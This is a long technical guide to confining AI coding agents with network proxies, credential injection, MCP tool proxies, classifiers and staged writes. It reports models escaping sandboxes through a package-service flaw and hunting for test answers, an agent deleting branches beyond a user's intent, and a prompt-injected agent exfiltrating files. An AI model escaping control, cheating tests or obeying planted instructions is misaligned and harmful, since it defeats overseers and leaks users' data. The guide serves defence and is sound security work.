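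With `--network none`, the container has no network interface except its own loopback, which leads nowhere outside. The shop can run the proxy on the host and let it listen on a Unix socket, a special file through which programs on one machine exchange data. The hardened command then needs two more options:

```bash
--mount type=bind,src=/run/jobs/4127/proxy.sock,dst=/run/proxy.sock,readonly \
--env HTTPS_PROXY=http://127.0.0.1:8080
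```

Python's package installer, pip, needs a network port rather than a socket file, so a small relay inside the container listens on port 8080 and copies everything to the socket. The agent could stop or rewrite the relay, but that would give it no extra access, because the socket leads only to the proxy. A microVM can use vsock, its direct channel to the host, in the same way.

Each job should have its own socket, so the proxy can identify which job sent a request by the socket it arrived on, whatever the request contains. In *Aegis OS* (2026), a system for running several coding agents on one machine, an agent can see the other agents' sockets, so every connection must also present a random token that belongs to one sandbox. Otherwise, an agent could connect to another agent's socket and use its permissions.

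GitHub's firewall for pipeline agents leaves the container connected to the network but uses rules inside the container to redirect each web connection to Squid, an open-source proxy. The container then drops the `NET_ADMIN` capability so that the agent can't change those rules. A second set of rules on the host blocks traffic to any other destination, except for DNS lookups, and also applies to containers that the agent starts. If the rules inside the container fail to load, the host rules stop the traffic, and if Squid crashes, connections time out.

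GitHub rejected the design that has no network interface because MCP servers start other processes, each of which would need its own setup. That objection seems to apply mainly to new containers, since an ordinary child process inherits its parent's network. The ticket shop's agent starts no containers, so the socket is simpler.

Strict routing breaks some programs. According to Anthropic's sandbox documentation, plain `ssh` and most database drivers fail in Claude Code's sandbox even when the host is on the allowlist, because they ignore the proxy variables and have no other route. Docker Sandboxes handles more of these cases because it also has a transparent proxy, which accepts connections from programs that aren't configured to use a proxy. But Docker says that only the proxy that programs are configured to use adds credentials for AI services.

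### One download through a tunnelling proxy

Suppose pip tries to download the new date library from `packages.ticketshop.example`. It sends the proxy a `CONNECT` request for that name on port 443, and the proxy checks its allowlist for the name. If the name isn't there, pip gets a "403 Forbidden" error. GitHub's proxy checks a blocklist first, which lets an operator allow `*.example.com` but block `internal.example.com`.

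If the name is allowed, the proxy finds its address, opens a connection and signals to pip that the tunnel is ready. After that, the proxy only copies bytes in both directions. Through the tunnel, pip sets up TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, with the package store itself and checks the store's certificate to confirm the server's identity. Then it requests the file.

The proxy reads only the host name and port number. It can log those along with the time and the amount of data, but not which file pip requested or whether the request was a download or an upload. It also relies on the host name it was given. Large hosting networks serve many sites from the same addresses, and Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to exploit this to reach a host that isn't on the list, a technique called domain fronting. This is mainly a concern for sites behind a big content network, and matters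 little for a package store on the shop's own server.

### The same download through a decrypting proxy

A decrypting proxy answers pip as if it were the package store. It presents a certificate for `packages.ticketshop.example` signed by its own certificate authority (CA). pip accepts the certificate because the operator added that CA to the container's list of trusted CAs. pip then sends its request, `GET /files/datelib-4.0.whl`, and the proxy decrypts it, checks it and forwards it to the real store over a second encrypted connection. The proxy has to check the real store's certificate because pip no longer can.

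The shop can now write much finer rules. For example, it can allow `GET` requests for anything under `/files/` and refuse every upload.

| | Tunnelling proxy | Decrypting proxy |
|---|---|---|
| What it can read | Host name and port | The whole request and response |
| What it can restrict | Hosts | Hosts, methods, paths, headers and sizes |
| What it can log | Host, time and data volume | Full web addresses and contents as well |
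| Can it add credentials? | No | Yes |
| Set-up in the sandbox | A route to the proxy | A route, plus trust in the proxy's CA |
| Programs that accept only one particular certificate | Work | Fail |

GitHub uses a tunnel by default because it preserves end-to-end encryption and requires no changes to the agent's programs. Operators who want to filter by URL path can enable decryption.

Whoever holds the CA's private key can impersonate any website to every machine that trusts the CA. GitHub therefore creates a new CA for each session, valid for at most a day, installs it only in the agent's container, and deletes the key during clean-up. Cloudflare (2026) also gives each of its cloud sandboxes a separate CA and keeps the private key in a process outside the sandbox. A company-wide CA would be less work, but one stolen key would compromise every job.

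The most common problem is that a program doesn't trust the new CA. In *Docker MCP Toolkit inside Docker Sandbox*, a thread on Docker's forum, a user asks how to make containers trust the proxy after a documentation search failed with a certificate error, though ordinary web search worked. Each container has its own list of trusted CAs, so adding the CA to the sandbox isn't enough for containers inside it. Turning off certificate checks would also remove the error, but the program would then accept a certificate from anyone.

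The shop can avoid most of this by giving programs the proxy's address in place of the service's. The `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` setting makes Claude Code send model requests unencrypted to a local port, where the proxy can read and change each one before forwarding it over HTTPS. pip also lets the operator choose the address of its package index. With both settings, the proxy can inspect traffic on the shop's two essential routes without a CA. Decryption is worth the extra work mainly when the agent needs services whose address the operator can't configure.

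### Name lookups

A computer normally looks up a host's address before connecting to it. This lookup can leak data because the hostname can contain text the agent chose. Lookups fail inside a container without a network interface, so that route is closed. Instead, pip passes the hostname to the proxy, which looks it up only if the allowlist permits it.

GitHub's container still needs DNS lookups, because a program that doesn't know about the proxy has to find a server's address before connecting. GitHub allows lookups only through chosen DNS servers, Google's by default, so the agent can't query an attacker's server directly. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from the company's AI red team, recommends the same restriction. This makes leaking data harder but still possible, because a trusted server forwards lookups for an unfamiliar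 domain to whoever runs that domain. Docker's *Default security posture* describes a stricter setup in which the sandbox's own DNS server enforces the network policy.

The proxy must also check the address that a name resolves to. The proxy runs on the host, so a name that resolves to `127.0.0.1` leads to the host's own services, which the sandbox is supposed to keep out of reach. On a rented cloud machine, `169.254.169.254` is the address of a service that can provide the machine's credentials. Claude Code's proxy blocks names that resolve only to such local addresses, but versions before 2.1.284 connected to any address an allowed name resolved to. Allowed names on the company's internal network still work, so the company has to decide which of them to allow.

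### A key that the agent can use but not read

The package store requires a token. With credential injection, the proxy adds the token to the request, so it never enters the sandbox. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains how this works in Docker Sandboxes, and the ticket shop could do it as follows:

1. The pipeline gives the real token to the proxy on the host. Inside the container, the variable that should hold the token contains a meaningless placeholder.
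2. pip sends its request with the placeholder in the authorisation header, the line of a request that proves who is asking.
3. The proxy checks that the shop has registered a token for this host.
4. The proxy overwrites the header with the real token, forwards the request and passes the response back to pip.

The proxy can replace a placeholder with the real token only if it can read the request. If an operator turns on injection in Claude Code but forgets decryption, the placeholder reaches the server unchanged and the login fails, but the token isn't exposed. Forgetting to specify which hosts may receive the token is worse, because Claude Code then inserts it in requests to every allowed host. With Docker's experimental custom secrets, the proxy replaces the placeholder wherever it appears in a request, including the body, so a service that stores or displays the body might expose the real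 value. Replacing a single header is safer when the service supports it.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tests a sandbox of this kind with 16 probes. Code inside the sandbox searched the environment variables and 12 places where credentials are often stored, and found none. The same code then requested GitHub's user page without supplying a credential, and GitHub returned the page for a logged-in user. The code could therefore act with the key's authority even though it could not read the key. All 16 probes gave the expected result, but they covered only known hiding places in one system.

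If the proxy holds the key, an attacker who hijacks the agent can't copy it and use it later from another machine. In the healthcare deployment described in *Caging the Agents*, the attacker would get access to the proxy's interface, which limits the number, destinations and size of requests. The proxy also replaced keys that an audit had found in shell settings, project files and configuration files that any user could read.

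The agent can still do everything the token permits while the job runs. If a proxy had held the PocketOS token and added it to requests, the agent could have sent the same deletion command and the proxy would have authenticated it. SSH agent forwarding, which Docker Sandboxes turns on by default, has the same limit. The private key stays on the host, but any process in the sandbox can request a signature and log in to any server that accepts the key, if the network policy allows the connection. The ticket shop should turn forwarding off because its job doesn't need it.

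Injecting a key at the proxy protects it from theft, but a hijacked agent can still misuse it through the proxy, so the key's permissions have to be narrow. The shop's token expires quickly and only allows downloads, so such an agent could do little with it.

### An approved domain can still receive stolen data

Anthropic learned from an outside report that a correct allowlist could still let data out. Claude Cowork has to contact `api.anthropic.com` to reach its model, so the proxy allowed that domain. In the attack, a malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and used the key to upload them through Anthropic's file service to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic explains that the proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the allowlist.

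Anthropic now regards an allowlist entry as a "capability grant" because allowing a domain for Cowork had also allowed uploads to any customer's account, although Cowork needed only its own. The same reasoning applies to any service with multiple functions or customers.

The fix was a proxy that decrypts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests that carry the Cowork session's own token, so a request with the attacker's key fails. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf. Anthropic could not put this check on its servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer's program.

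Anthropic runs this proxy inside the virtual machine, where code that became root could presumably interfere with it. The ticket shop can run the same check on the host, because its proxy can already match each socket to its job. The proxy can also overwrite the authorisation header, replacing an attacker's key with the shop's own so that any upload goes to the shop's account. This works only if the proxy removes keys from every header where the service accepts them.

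For each domain, the shop can compare what the repair needs with what else the domain offers:

| Destination | What the repair needs | What else a plain domain entry would allow | Narrower rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests to the model | File uploads, including to other customers' accounts | Only the model's path, always with the shop's key |
| Package store | Downloads | Publishing or replacing packages | Only `GET`, with a download token |
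| Code host | Nothing, since the pipeline supplies the clone | Public posts, comments and new repositories | No entry |

The code host is the easiest allowlist entry to get wrong, because nearly every development tool expects to reach it. *Aegis OS* gives the example of an agent whose GitHub token works only on `api.github.com`. The agent could still use the token to publish private code as a gist, a snippet that GitHub hosts at a public address. Docker's built-in settings for GitHub credentials also have the proxy add the user's token to requests to `gist.github.com`. Docker warns that its default allowlist contains broad entries such as `*.googleapis.com`, which cover many services besides Google's AI models. An operator should narrow these defaults before running an agent on private code.

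Narrow rules take work to maintain because a service can change its paths without notice, and the outdated rule then breaks the build. When a person is present, Claude Code can ask before it contacts a new host. NVIDIA recommends asking every time, because a saved approval can help a later attack. The ticket shop's evening repair runs unattended, so its proxy should refuse unknown requests and log them for review in the morning.

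Even a plain list of allowed domains is useful. NVIDIA lists control of outgoing traffic first among its mandatory measures, because without it an attacker can send data to any site or open a remote connection into the sandbox. A domain list would also have stopped the credential leak in Anthropic's February exercise. Path and account rules are worth the extra work when an allowed service can store or publish what the agent sends.

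### When the proxy itself fails

A proxy that protects the agent's keys is an attractive target. It handles requests that a hijacked agent wrote, it may hold several credentials, and it can reach the internet when the agent can't. If it decrypts traffic, it can also change it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) studies routers, services that forward requests to several model providers. A dishonest router could alter one shell command in a model's reply, and the coding agent would run the altered version on the developer's machine. The paper proposes decrypting only inside an enclave, a part of the processor's memory that the machine's owner can't read, after the client has checked which program runs there. This suits a rented router, but the ticket shop already trusts its own host, so it gets more from keeping its proxy small and separate.

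Anthropic's allowlist proxy failed, and like the other parts of its products that failed, it was custom code. The shop should therefore prefer an established program, such as Squid or Envoy, to writing its own. But established programs also have unknown flaws, as OpenAI discovered in July 2026.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, in sandboxes with no direct internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), the permitted route was an internal service that fetched software packages and kept copies of them. The models found a previously unknown flaw in this service and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for answers to the test. Fortune (2026) names the service as Artifactory, made by the company JFrog, which has since fixed the flaw.

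The technical report by OpenAI shows that some of the defences worked. When one agent with root on the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly, the network controls blocked it. The agent got out through the package service instead. That service needed access to outside sites to work, so anyone who could misuse it had an indirect path to the internet.

After an earlier break-in, OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, removed a credential that many sandboxes shared, and blocked the vulnerable functions. Tests resumed on 7 July, but the next day agents reached the internet through a different flaw. OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity on 19 July.

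These conditions were unusual because the task was to find and exploit flaws, and OpenAI had turned off safeguards that it uses in its products. In later experiments, adding the instructions and surrounding software of a normal product cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. An agent fixing a date test is far less likely to look for flaws in a proxy. But a hijacked agent might look for them if the attacker asks, and the models have shown that they can succeed.

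OpenAI has since changed the network around its research sandboxes so that one flaw should no longer be enough:

- High-risk workloads may not reach the internet either directly or through another system. If they need web content, they can use only a dedicated service that supplies stored copies.
- Two separate layers restrict the network, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster of machines. Neither a sandbox nor a service that an agent has taken over should be able to change them.
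- OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces the supporting services that sandboxes can still contact.
- Independent monitors raise an alert when something tries to get around the restrictions or sends unusual amounts of data.

OpenAI acknowledged that the strict controls it imposed right after the incident slowed its research. It has not yet published results showing how well the new design works.

The number of layers matters less than whether they can fail separately. GitHub's setup has three: the rules in the container, the rules on the host and Squid's allowlist. GitHub says that an attacker must defeat all three to get data out, but taking over Squid would be enough, because the other two layers send traffic to Squid and the host's rules let Squid connect to any address.

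The ticket shop can copy the main ideas with little effort. Its package store should have no route to the internet. A separate job, without an agent, can copy new packages into the store from the public registries. The agent then has to wait for any package the store lacks, but the date library is already there because the failed build used it. The proxy should run without root in its own container and hold only the current job's credentials. The cloud provider's firewall can restrict the proxy to the package store and the model provider, so that a flaw in the proxy doesn't give the agent access to the whole internet. Such firewalls usually filter by IP address, and a model provider may change its addresses, so the shop will occasionally have to update the rule or accept a wider range.

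## How does a tool proxy decide which calls may run?

A tool proxy sits between an agent and its MCP servers. It shows the agent only some of the servers' tools and checks each call before a server carries it out. To do this, it reads the text inside each request, which specifies the tool and its target. A plain network proxy may be unable to distinguish a request to restart a test copy of a website from one to restart the live site, because both may go to the same host and path.

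Suppose the ticket shop adds a third MCP server, for operations. Its `restart_service` tool restarts a program such as the web server, and its `run_migration` tool runs a script that changes the structure of a database. The date repair might need both. The shop's staging site, a private copy for testing, has to restart to load the new library, and the library might need a new database column to store time zones.

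### One restart, from the tool list to the log

The proxy first has to identify which agent sent a request. The July 2026 version of the protocol has no sessions, so every request carries the client's name and version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). But the client fills in those details itself, so a hijacked agent could enter any name. The ticket shop's proxy can instead identify the agent by its job's own socket, as the shop's network proxy does. The systems behind the MCP server can't do this check for the proxy. According to *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), they receive only the server's identity, not which agent made the request or why.

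The agent then requests the tool list. Each entry has a name, a description and a schema that defines the arguments the tool accepts. The proxy collects the lists from all three servers, removes the tools this agent may not use, and returns the rest. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), allows the list to depend on the caller's permissions. It also recommends adding a prefix to tool names when two servers might use the same name, so the restart tool appears as `ops.restart_service`.

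When the staging site needs its restart, the agent sends a call like this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "ops.restart_service",
    "arguments": {"service": "web", "environment": "staging"}
  }
}
```

The proxy checks again that the agent may use the tool, because a hidden tool still exists and the agent might know its name from the documentation or from a planted instruction. Learn Cloud Native (2026) describes this second check in agentgateway, an open-source MCP gateway that runs it on every call.

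Next, the proxy checks the arguments against the schema. The shop's schema should require both arguments, accept only `staging` or `production` as the environment, and reject any other arguments. A call with a missing or misspelled environment then fails before the proxy applies any rules to it.

If the policy allows the call, the proxy adds a credential that the agent never holds and forwards the request. This credential should work only in staging. Even if the call is labeled `staging`, a bug in the operations server could send the restart to a machine outside staging, where the credential would fail. PocketOS lacked this protection because the token its agent found during a staging task also worked in production.

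The server restarts the program and returns a result. The proxy inspects the result, passes it to the agent, and logs the agent, tool, arguments and decision. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a log in which each record contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so a changed entry no longer matches the fingerprint in the next record.

These checks work only if the agent can't alter or avoid them. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four general-purpose agents in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* and found that all four enforced their file rules at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text. An attacker who takes over that code may be able to turn off the rules. The ticket shop therefore runs its tool proxy outside the sandbox, and the shop's network proxy refuses direct connections to the operations server. The tool proxy doesn't see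 commands that the agent runs in its own shell, so the sandbox has to limit those.

### A policy for restarts and migrations

The following policy is short enough for anyone at the shop to check. Its syntax is simplified and not specific to any product. A full version would also list the issue-tracker and deployment-request tools.

```yaml
agent: build-repair
default: deny
rules:                 # the first matching rule decides
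  - tool: ops.restart_service
    when: {environment: staging}
    action: allow
    limit: 3 per job

  - tool: ops.restart_service
    when: {environment: production}
    action: deny
    reason: Only the release job may restart production.

  - tool: ops.run_migration
    action: ask
    approvers: database-team
```

Suppose the agent makes three calls during the date repair:

| Call | Decision | What the proxy does |
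|---|---|---|
| Restart `web` in staging | Allow | Adds the staging credential and forwards the call |
| Restart `web` in production | Deny | Returns the reason without contacting the server |
| Run migration `0042_event_timezone` in production | Ask | Saves the call and notifies the database team |

The proxy limits staging restarts because an agent stuck in a loop can do damage with a permitted call. A fourth restart in the same job would fail.

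The default would have blocked the production restart even without the second rule, but the rule lets the proxy return a reason for the refusal. MCP has one kind of error for malformed requests and unknown tools, and another for problems the model might be able to correct. If the proxy returns the refusal as the second kind, the agent is more likely to stop trying and mention the restart in its pull request.

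The database team should approve the migration on a page that the sandbox can't reach. MCP lets a server pause a call and ask for confirmation, but the answer comes back through the client, the program that runs the agent. At the ticket shop, the client runs inside the sandbox, so a hijacked agent could approve its own migration. The approval has to cover the script's contents as well as its name, or the agent could change the file afterwards. Since nobody is likely to answer in the evening, the agent reports the migration as pending and finishes its job. A separate job can run the script after approval.

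In agentgateway, the standard rules for authorising tools can check a tool's name but not its arguments. The operator has to write a separate policy for arguments, which is easy to miss. With only the standard rules, an operator could allow restarts in every environment, block them all, or split the tool into `restart_staging` and `restart_production` and hide the second from the agent.

The July version of MCP gives proxies another way to check calls. HTTP requests now repeat the tool's name in a header, and a server can choose arguments to be repeated there too. The Agentic AI Foundation gives the environment as an example of an argument a gateway can act on. If the header contained `staging` and the body contained `production`, the proxy might approve one and the server carry out the other. MCP therefore requires servers that read the body to reject any mismatch. An older server may not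 do so, so the ticket shop's proxy should base its decision on the body.

A tool's name alone doesn't show whether a call is harmful. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) rescored 258 recorded runs in which somebody had tried to hijack an agent. The attack success rate was 21.7% when any use of the attacker's chosen tool counted as a success, but 1.2% when only calls whose arguments served the attacker's goal counted. The first method overstated the rate because agents had often used the same tool, such as a database query, for their legitimate task. A policy based on names alone can't distinguish these calls, so it must either block the legitimate query or allow the harmful one.

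### Hiding a tool or telling the agent not to use it

An operator could list the permitted tools in the agent's instructions instead of filtering. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared the two approaches using a registry of 507 tools for services such as payments, messaging and user accounts. Each of the 200 adversarial tasks pushed an agent with one role towards a tool that belonged to another role. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000.

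Uppala ran every task on three models under three conditions. In the unfiltered condition, the model saw between 71 and 182 tools, permitted and forbidden, with no guidance. In the second, the instructions also listed the permitted tools by name and prohibited all others. In the third, a proxy removed the forbidden tools before the model saw the list. The results show how often each model chose a forbidden tool:

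| Model | Unfiltered | Allowlist in the prompt | Filtered by the proxy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

False claims of authority, like the one in the refund task, were especially effective on Haiku. It chose a forbidden tool in 96% of such tasks without guidance and in 22% when its instructions included the allowlist.

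The zeros follow from the proxy's design. A model can't select a tool that isn't on its list, and if it invents the name anyway, the proxy's second check refuses the call. Any model would get the same result, provided that the proxy identifies the agent correctly and the operator has labelled the tools correctly, so the result doesn't measure how well the models behave.

The other percentages depend much more on the set-up. All three models are small by current standards, and Uppala forced them to choose a tool on every task, so they could not refuse or ask a question. A follow-up without that requirement included 100 requests that no permitted tool could fulfil. Haiku made no tool call in 99% of them when given only the allowlist prompt. Forced choice therefore probably accounts for much of Haiku's 11.5%, although these requests differed from the adversarial ones. Llama refrained from calling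 a tool in only 13% of cases with the prompt and 29% with filtering.

Even with the forbidden tools hidden, Llama used some permitted tool in 71% of the requests that it had no proper means of fulfilling. But Uppala didn't test what harm a model can do with permitted tools. At the ticket shop, hiding the production restart doesn't stop the agent from putting a password in a public comment if commenting is part of its job.

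The follow-up also included 140 ordinary requests that the agent was authorised to carry out. The proxy blocked none of the permitted calls, but the models' success rates changed with the list they saw:

| Model | Unfiltered | Allowlist in the prompt | Filtered by the proxy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.3% | 60.7% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6% | 77.9% | 82.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.4% | 19.3% | 18.6% |

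Uppala warns against attributing these differences to the proxy itself, since each condition gave the model different tools to choose from. Still, Qwen's drop of 12 percentage points is a good reason for an operator to rerun normal tasks after changing the list.

Filtering takes little time. Across 1,000 requests on one machine, the proxy took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to produce the filtered list of tools, and 99% of requests took less than 4.5 milliseconds. The database query that looked up the tools took most of that time. A busy network would add to these times, but a call to the model usually takes far longer.

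A shorter tool list also saves money. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven MCP gateways while adding up to 1,500 irrelevant tools. Four gateways gave the agent every tool at once, and three let it look up tools as needed. With GPT-5.4 and all 1,500 extra tools, the full lists used an average of 233,300 tokens (pieces of text that the model processes) per turn, compared with 12,600 for the gateways with look-up. With no extra tools, the full lists were faster, averaging 20.8 seconds per task compared with 30.1, because looking up tools takes extra steps.

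In tests with GPT-5.1, attacks through malicious tools also succeeded less often on gateways with look-up (about 16% of the time) than on those with full lists (41–52%). Look-up gives hostile text fewer chances to reach the model. But it doesn't restrict the agent's access, because the agent can still call any tool it finds. The ticket shop's agent needs perhaps a dozen tools, so a short, fixed list is simpler and safer.

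### Should a model review the calls?

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, and a colleague can read it before it takes effect. It works well for an argument like the environment, which has two possible values, but less well for free text. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (2026) gives the example of a user who is allowed to create issues in a project tracker and puts somebody's social security number in one. A rule can catch the number by its format, but it would probably miss a customer's medical history in ordinary prose or a database password that looks like any other word.

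A second model can read the text and judge whether the action fits the task. In Son's system, every call passes through checks on its format, the agent's trust level, its call rate and suspicious phrases. A model then rates the call as safe or dangerous, and a final set of rules applies the operator's policy. The fixed checks and the log entry took 11.3 microseconds in total, while the model took about 358 milliseconds, roughly 30,000 times as long. The model's delay is still tolerable for an agent that makes a few tool calls a minute.

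Son tested the system on 101 prompts, 37 of them dangerous. Without the model, the system's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed dangers and false alarms, fell from 0.789 to 0.357. This is good evidence that general-purpose rules miss a lot, but it applies less to the ticket shop's policy, which refuses every unlisted tool. Son's system also denies all calls when the model is unavailable, so a model outage stops the agent.

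The most detailed error rates come from auto mode, a Claude Code feature in which a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, handles most approvals instead of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence its decisions, and text planted in a file doesn't reach it directly.

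The classifier works in two stages. A quick yes-or-no check looks at each action and tends towards blocking. If it objects, the model reasons through the case before deciding. Anthropic measured both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, such as deleting branches on a shared server after a vague request to tidy up:

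| | Ordinary calls blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage makes the feature usable but causes more misses. With only 52 overeager actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

The classifier misses 17% of overeager actions. If the misses are independent, an agent that attempts five such actions has a 61% chance (1 − 0.83⁵) of getting at least one through. Claude Code stops an unattended job after three blocked actions in a row, which lowers the chance to 43% (1 − 0.83³) if the attempts are consecutive.

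The misses are probably not independent, though. Anthropic found that in most of them, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. The same error could let a series of actions through. For a given miss rate, that would mean fewer sessions with a miss, but more damage in those sessions.

Later results look better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their normal permission prompts. The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects. But they also became less attentive during a session, stopping about 17% of the commands early on and about 5% after 50 prompts, and tired developers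 may well do the same at work.

In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its models in auto mode. The classifier contributed little to this result, because the average success rate without it was only 0.09%. Review seems to help more when the agent is more vulnerable to injection. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, automatic review cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

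Other tests are less encouraging. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an 81% miss rate in an outside test of auto mode on operations work such as service restarts, often with vague instructions. Shaw compared a model reviewer with simpler controls on 43 attacks and 52 ordinary tasks. Only one attack succeeded without any defence. Limiting the agent to the tools the task required stopped that attack, but the model reviewer let it through. The reviewer also raised the number of unfinished ordinary tasks from four to six. Shaw acknowledges that a single successful attack can't settle which defence is better, but the test shows that adding a reviewer doesn't guarantee any gain.

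For the ticket shop, fixed rules should determine whether restarts and migrations may run. A model reviewer would be useful for comments and pull requests, where the wording can cause harm. The reviewer should be able to block a call or send it to a person, but never to allow a call that the rules refuse. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production.

### What comes back from a tool

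A permitted call can return a hostile result. For example, the agent might read an issue about the date bug through the shop's issue tracker. The tracker and its MCP server both work correctly, but a stranger wrote the issue and included an instruction to copy the job's configuration into a comment. The choice of gateway won't help much here, since Zheng and colleagues found no clear difference between their two types of gateway when hostile text arrived in tool results.

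A tool proxy can inspect each result before the agent reads it. Anthropic prefers this to searching the logs later, because once a poisoned result has misled the agent, the log may show only a successful, authorised request. A small, fast model can do the inspection. When Claude Code's scanner finds a suspicious passage, it adds a warning to the result and still passes the text on. This keeps a false alarm from breaking the task, but the agent still reads any hostile text, so the protection depends on the agent heeding the warning.

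The proxy can also remove secrets from results. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection against agents, includes a defence that checks tool output for passwords, sensitive paths and risky commands, and rewrites secrets before they enter the agent's records. For long results, it samples only the beginning, middle and end, which saves time but leaves the rest unchecked. Because these checks happen after the call has run, they can't undo its effects, such as deleting a table.

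Some tools don't need to return free text. MCP lets a server declare the format of its results, and the ticket shop could limit the result of a restart to a time and a status of `ok` or `failed`. The proxy would then discard any result that doesn't fit the format. A stranger's issue can't be reduced this way, because the agent needs the description of the bug.

Tool descriptions are another source of hostile text, since the model reads them when it chooses a tool. The proxy can store a copy of each description and schema that someone in the organization has approved, and hide the tool if either changes. Scanners can help with the first approval, but they can miss a tool that is accurately described and still far too powerful for most agents. In an example from Microsoft, a scanner finds no threats in a tool whose description is "Execute arbitrary shell commands".

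### Tool servers that run on the host

A tool server has its own access to files and networks, which may be much wider than the agent's. With Docker Sandboxes, the agent gets a single MCP address inside its microVM, while the registered servers and their login credentials are managed on the host, according to Docker's *MCP gateway*. A workshop by the Docker community site Collabnix warns that local servers also run on the host, with the user's full permissions.

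Suppose a developer at the ticket shop installs a local server that searches documents, and its search tool accepts any folder. The sandbox hides the developer's home directory from the agent, but the server can read it. A hijacked agent can call the tool on that directory and get the files' contents back as an ordinary result, without escaping from the microVM. Only an argument rule in the tool proxy would block the call, if somebody has written one.

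The ticket shop would be safer if it also confined its MCP servers. It can run each one in a separate container, as a non-root user, with only the files and network connections its tools need. The document server would get one read-only folder, and the operations server would get only a route to the staging machines. Each server should accept connections only from the tool proxy, because an agent that could connect to a server directly from the sandbox could bypass the policy.

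Using a remote server from an outside company removes the risk to the host, but the server can change at any time after approval. Anthropic points out this risk and notes that an operator can read the code of a local server and pin its version. It advises treating unreviewed remote tools as untrusted and testing them first on fake data, in an environment where they can do little harm. Checking tool descriptions for changes would not detect a remote server that keeps its description but starts to handle the data differently. For tools that can restart services or alter a database, the ticket shop is better off running a version it has reviewed.

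## How do an agent's changes get from the sandbox to production?

An agent's change usually reaches production through pipeline jobs that have far more access than the agent does. At the ticket shop, the sandbox hides the deployment key and the tool proxy blocks production restarts. But if the deployment job runs a build script that the agent has edited, that script can still use the key. The usual remedy is a staged write, in which the agent only proposes a change and a separate, more privileged step checks and applies it.

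### How an agent gains rights through a pipeline job

An agent may run in a sandbox, but the jobs it triggers can have production credentials, wider network access and permission to deploy. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) calls this privilege amplification. The agent may also be able to read these jobs' logs, where a failed command can leave a token. By starting several permitted jobs in a row, it can bypass an approval that normally comes before a deployment. It can do all this without exploiting a software flaw or escaping the sandbox.

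Goel ran a small test of the idea using a GPT-5.1 agent with a tool for running pipelines. In one scenario, pipeline scripts sent secrets out in all ten runs. With a policy check added, they did so in none of ten, and the agent still finished every task. In another scenario, repository files contained planted instructions. A content filter reduced unsafe runs only from nine in ten to five in ten, because the planted text was hard to tell from material the task needed.

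Goel built these scenarios to illustrate the risks, so the rates can't be used to estimate the risk in ordinary pipelines. Zero leaks in ten runs is also compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 26% in these tests. Still, the results suggest that checking what a privileged job will run is easier than filtering everything the agent reads.

The ticket shop can block the most direct routes with a few rules. Jobs that run the agent's unreviewed code get no secrets. The deployment job takes its scripts from the main branch, never from the agent's branch. The agent can read the logs of test jobs but not of deployment jobs. The deployment tool that the agent calls at the end of a repair only records a request.

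### Staged writes in GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows builds staged writes into an ordinary pipeline. GitHub (2026) opened it as a public preview in June, and it became generally available on 28 October, according to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*. The operator describes a task in plain English in a Markdown file, and a compiler turns the file into a standard GitHub Actions workflow. GitHub lists the analysis of failed builds among the uses, so the ticket shop could run its date repair this way. The settings at the top of the file might include:

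```yaml
permissions:
  contents: read
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    max: 1
  add-comment:
    max: 1
```

The agent can then read the repository and propose at most one pull request and one comment.

The agent runs in a container that holds no keys. Its web traffic goes through GitHub's Squid-based firewall. Its model requests go to an API proxy, a separate container that adds the provider's key. GitHub warns against relying on this proxy to authenticate code running in the agent's container, so a planted script could presumably use the model at the shop's expense. Tool calls go to an MCP gateway in another container, which starts the MCP servers and keeps their credentials. One of those servers lets the agent read issues and code on GitHub but not change them.

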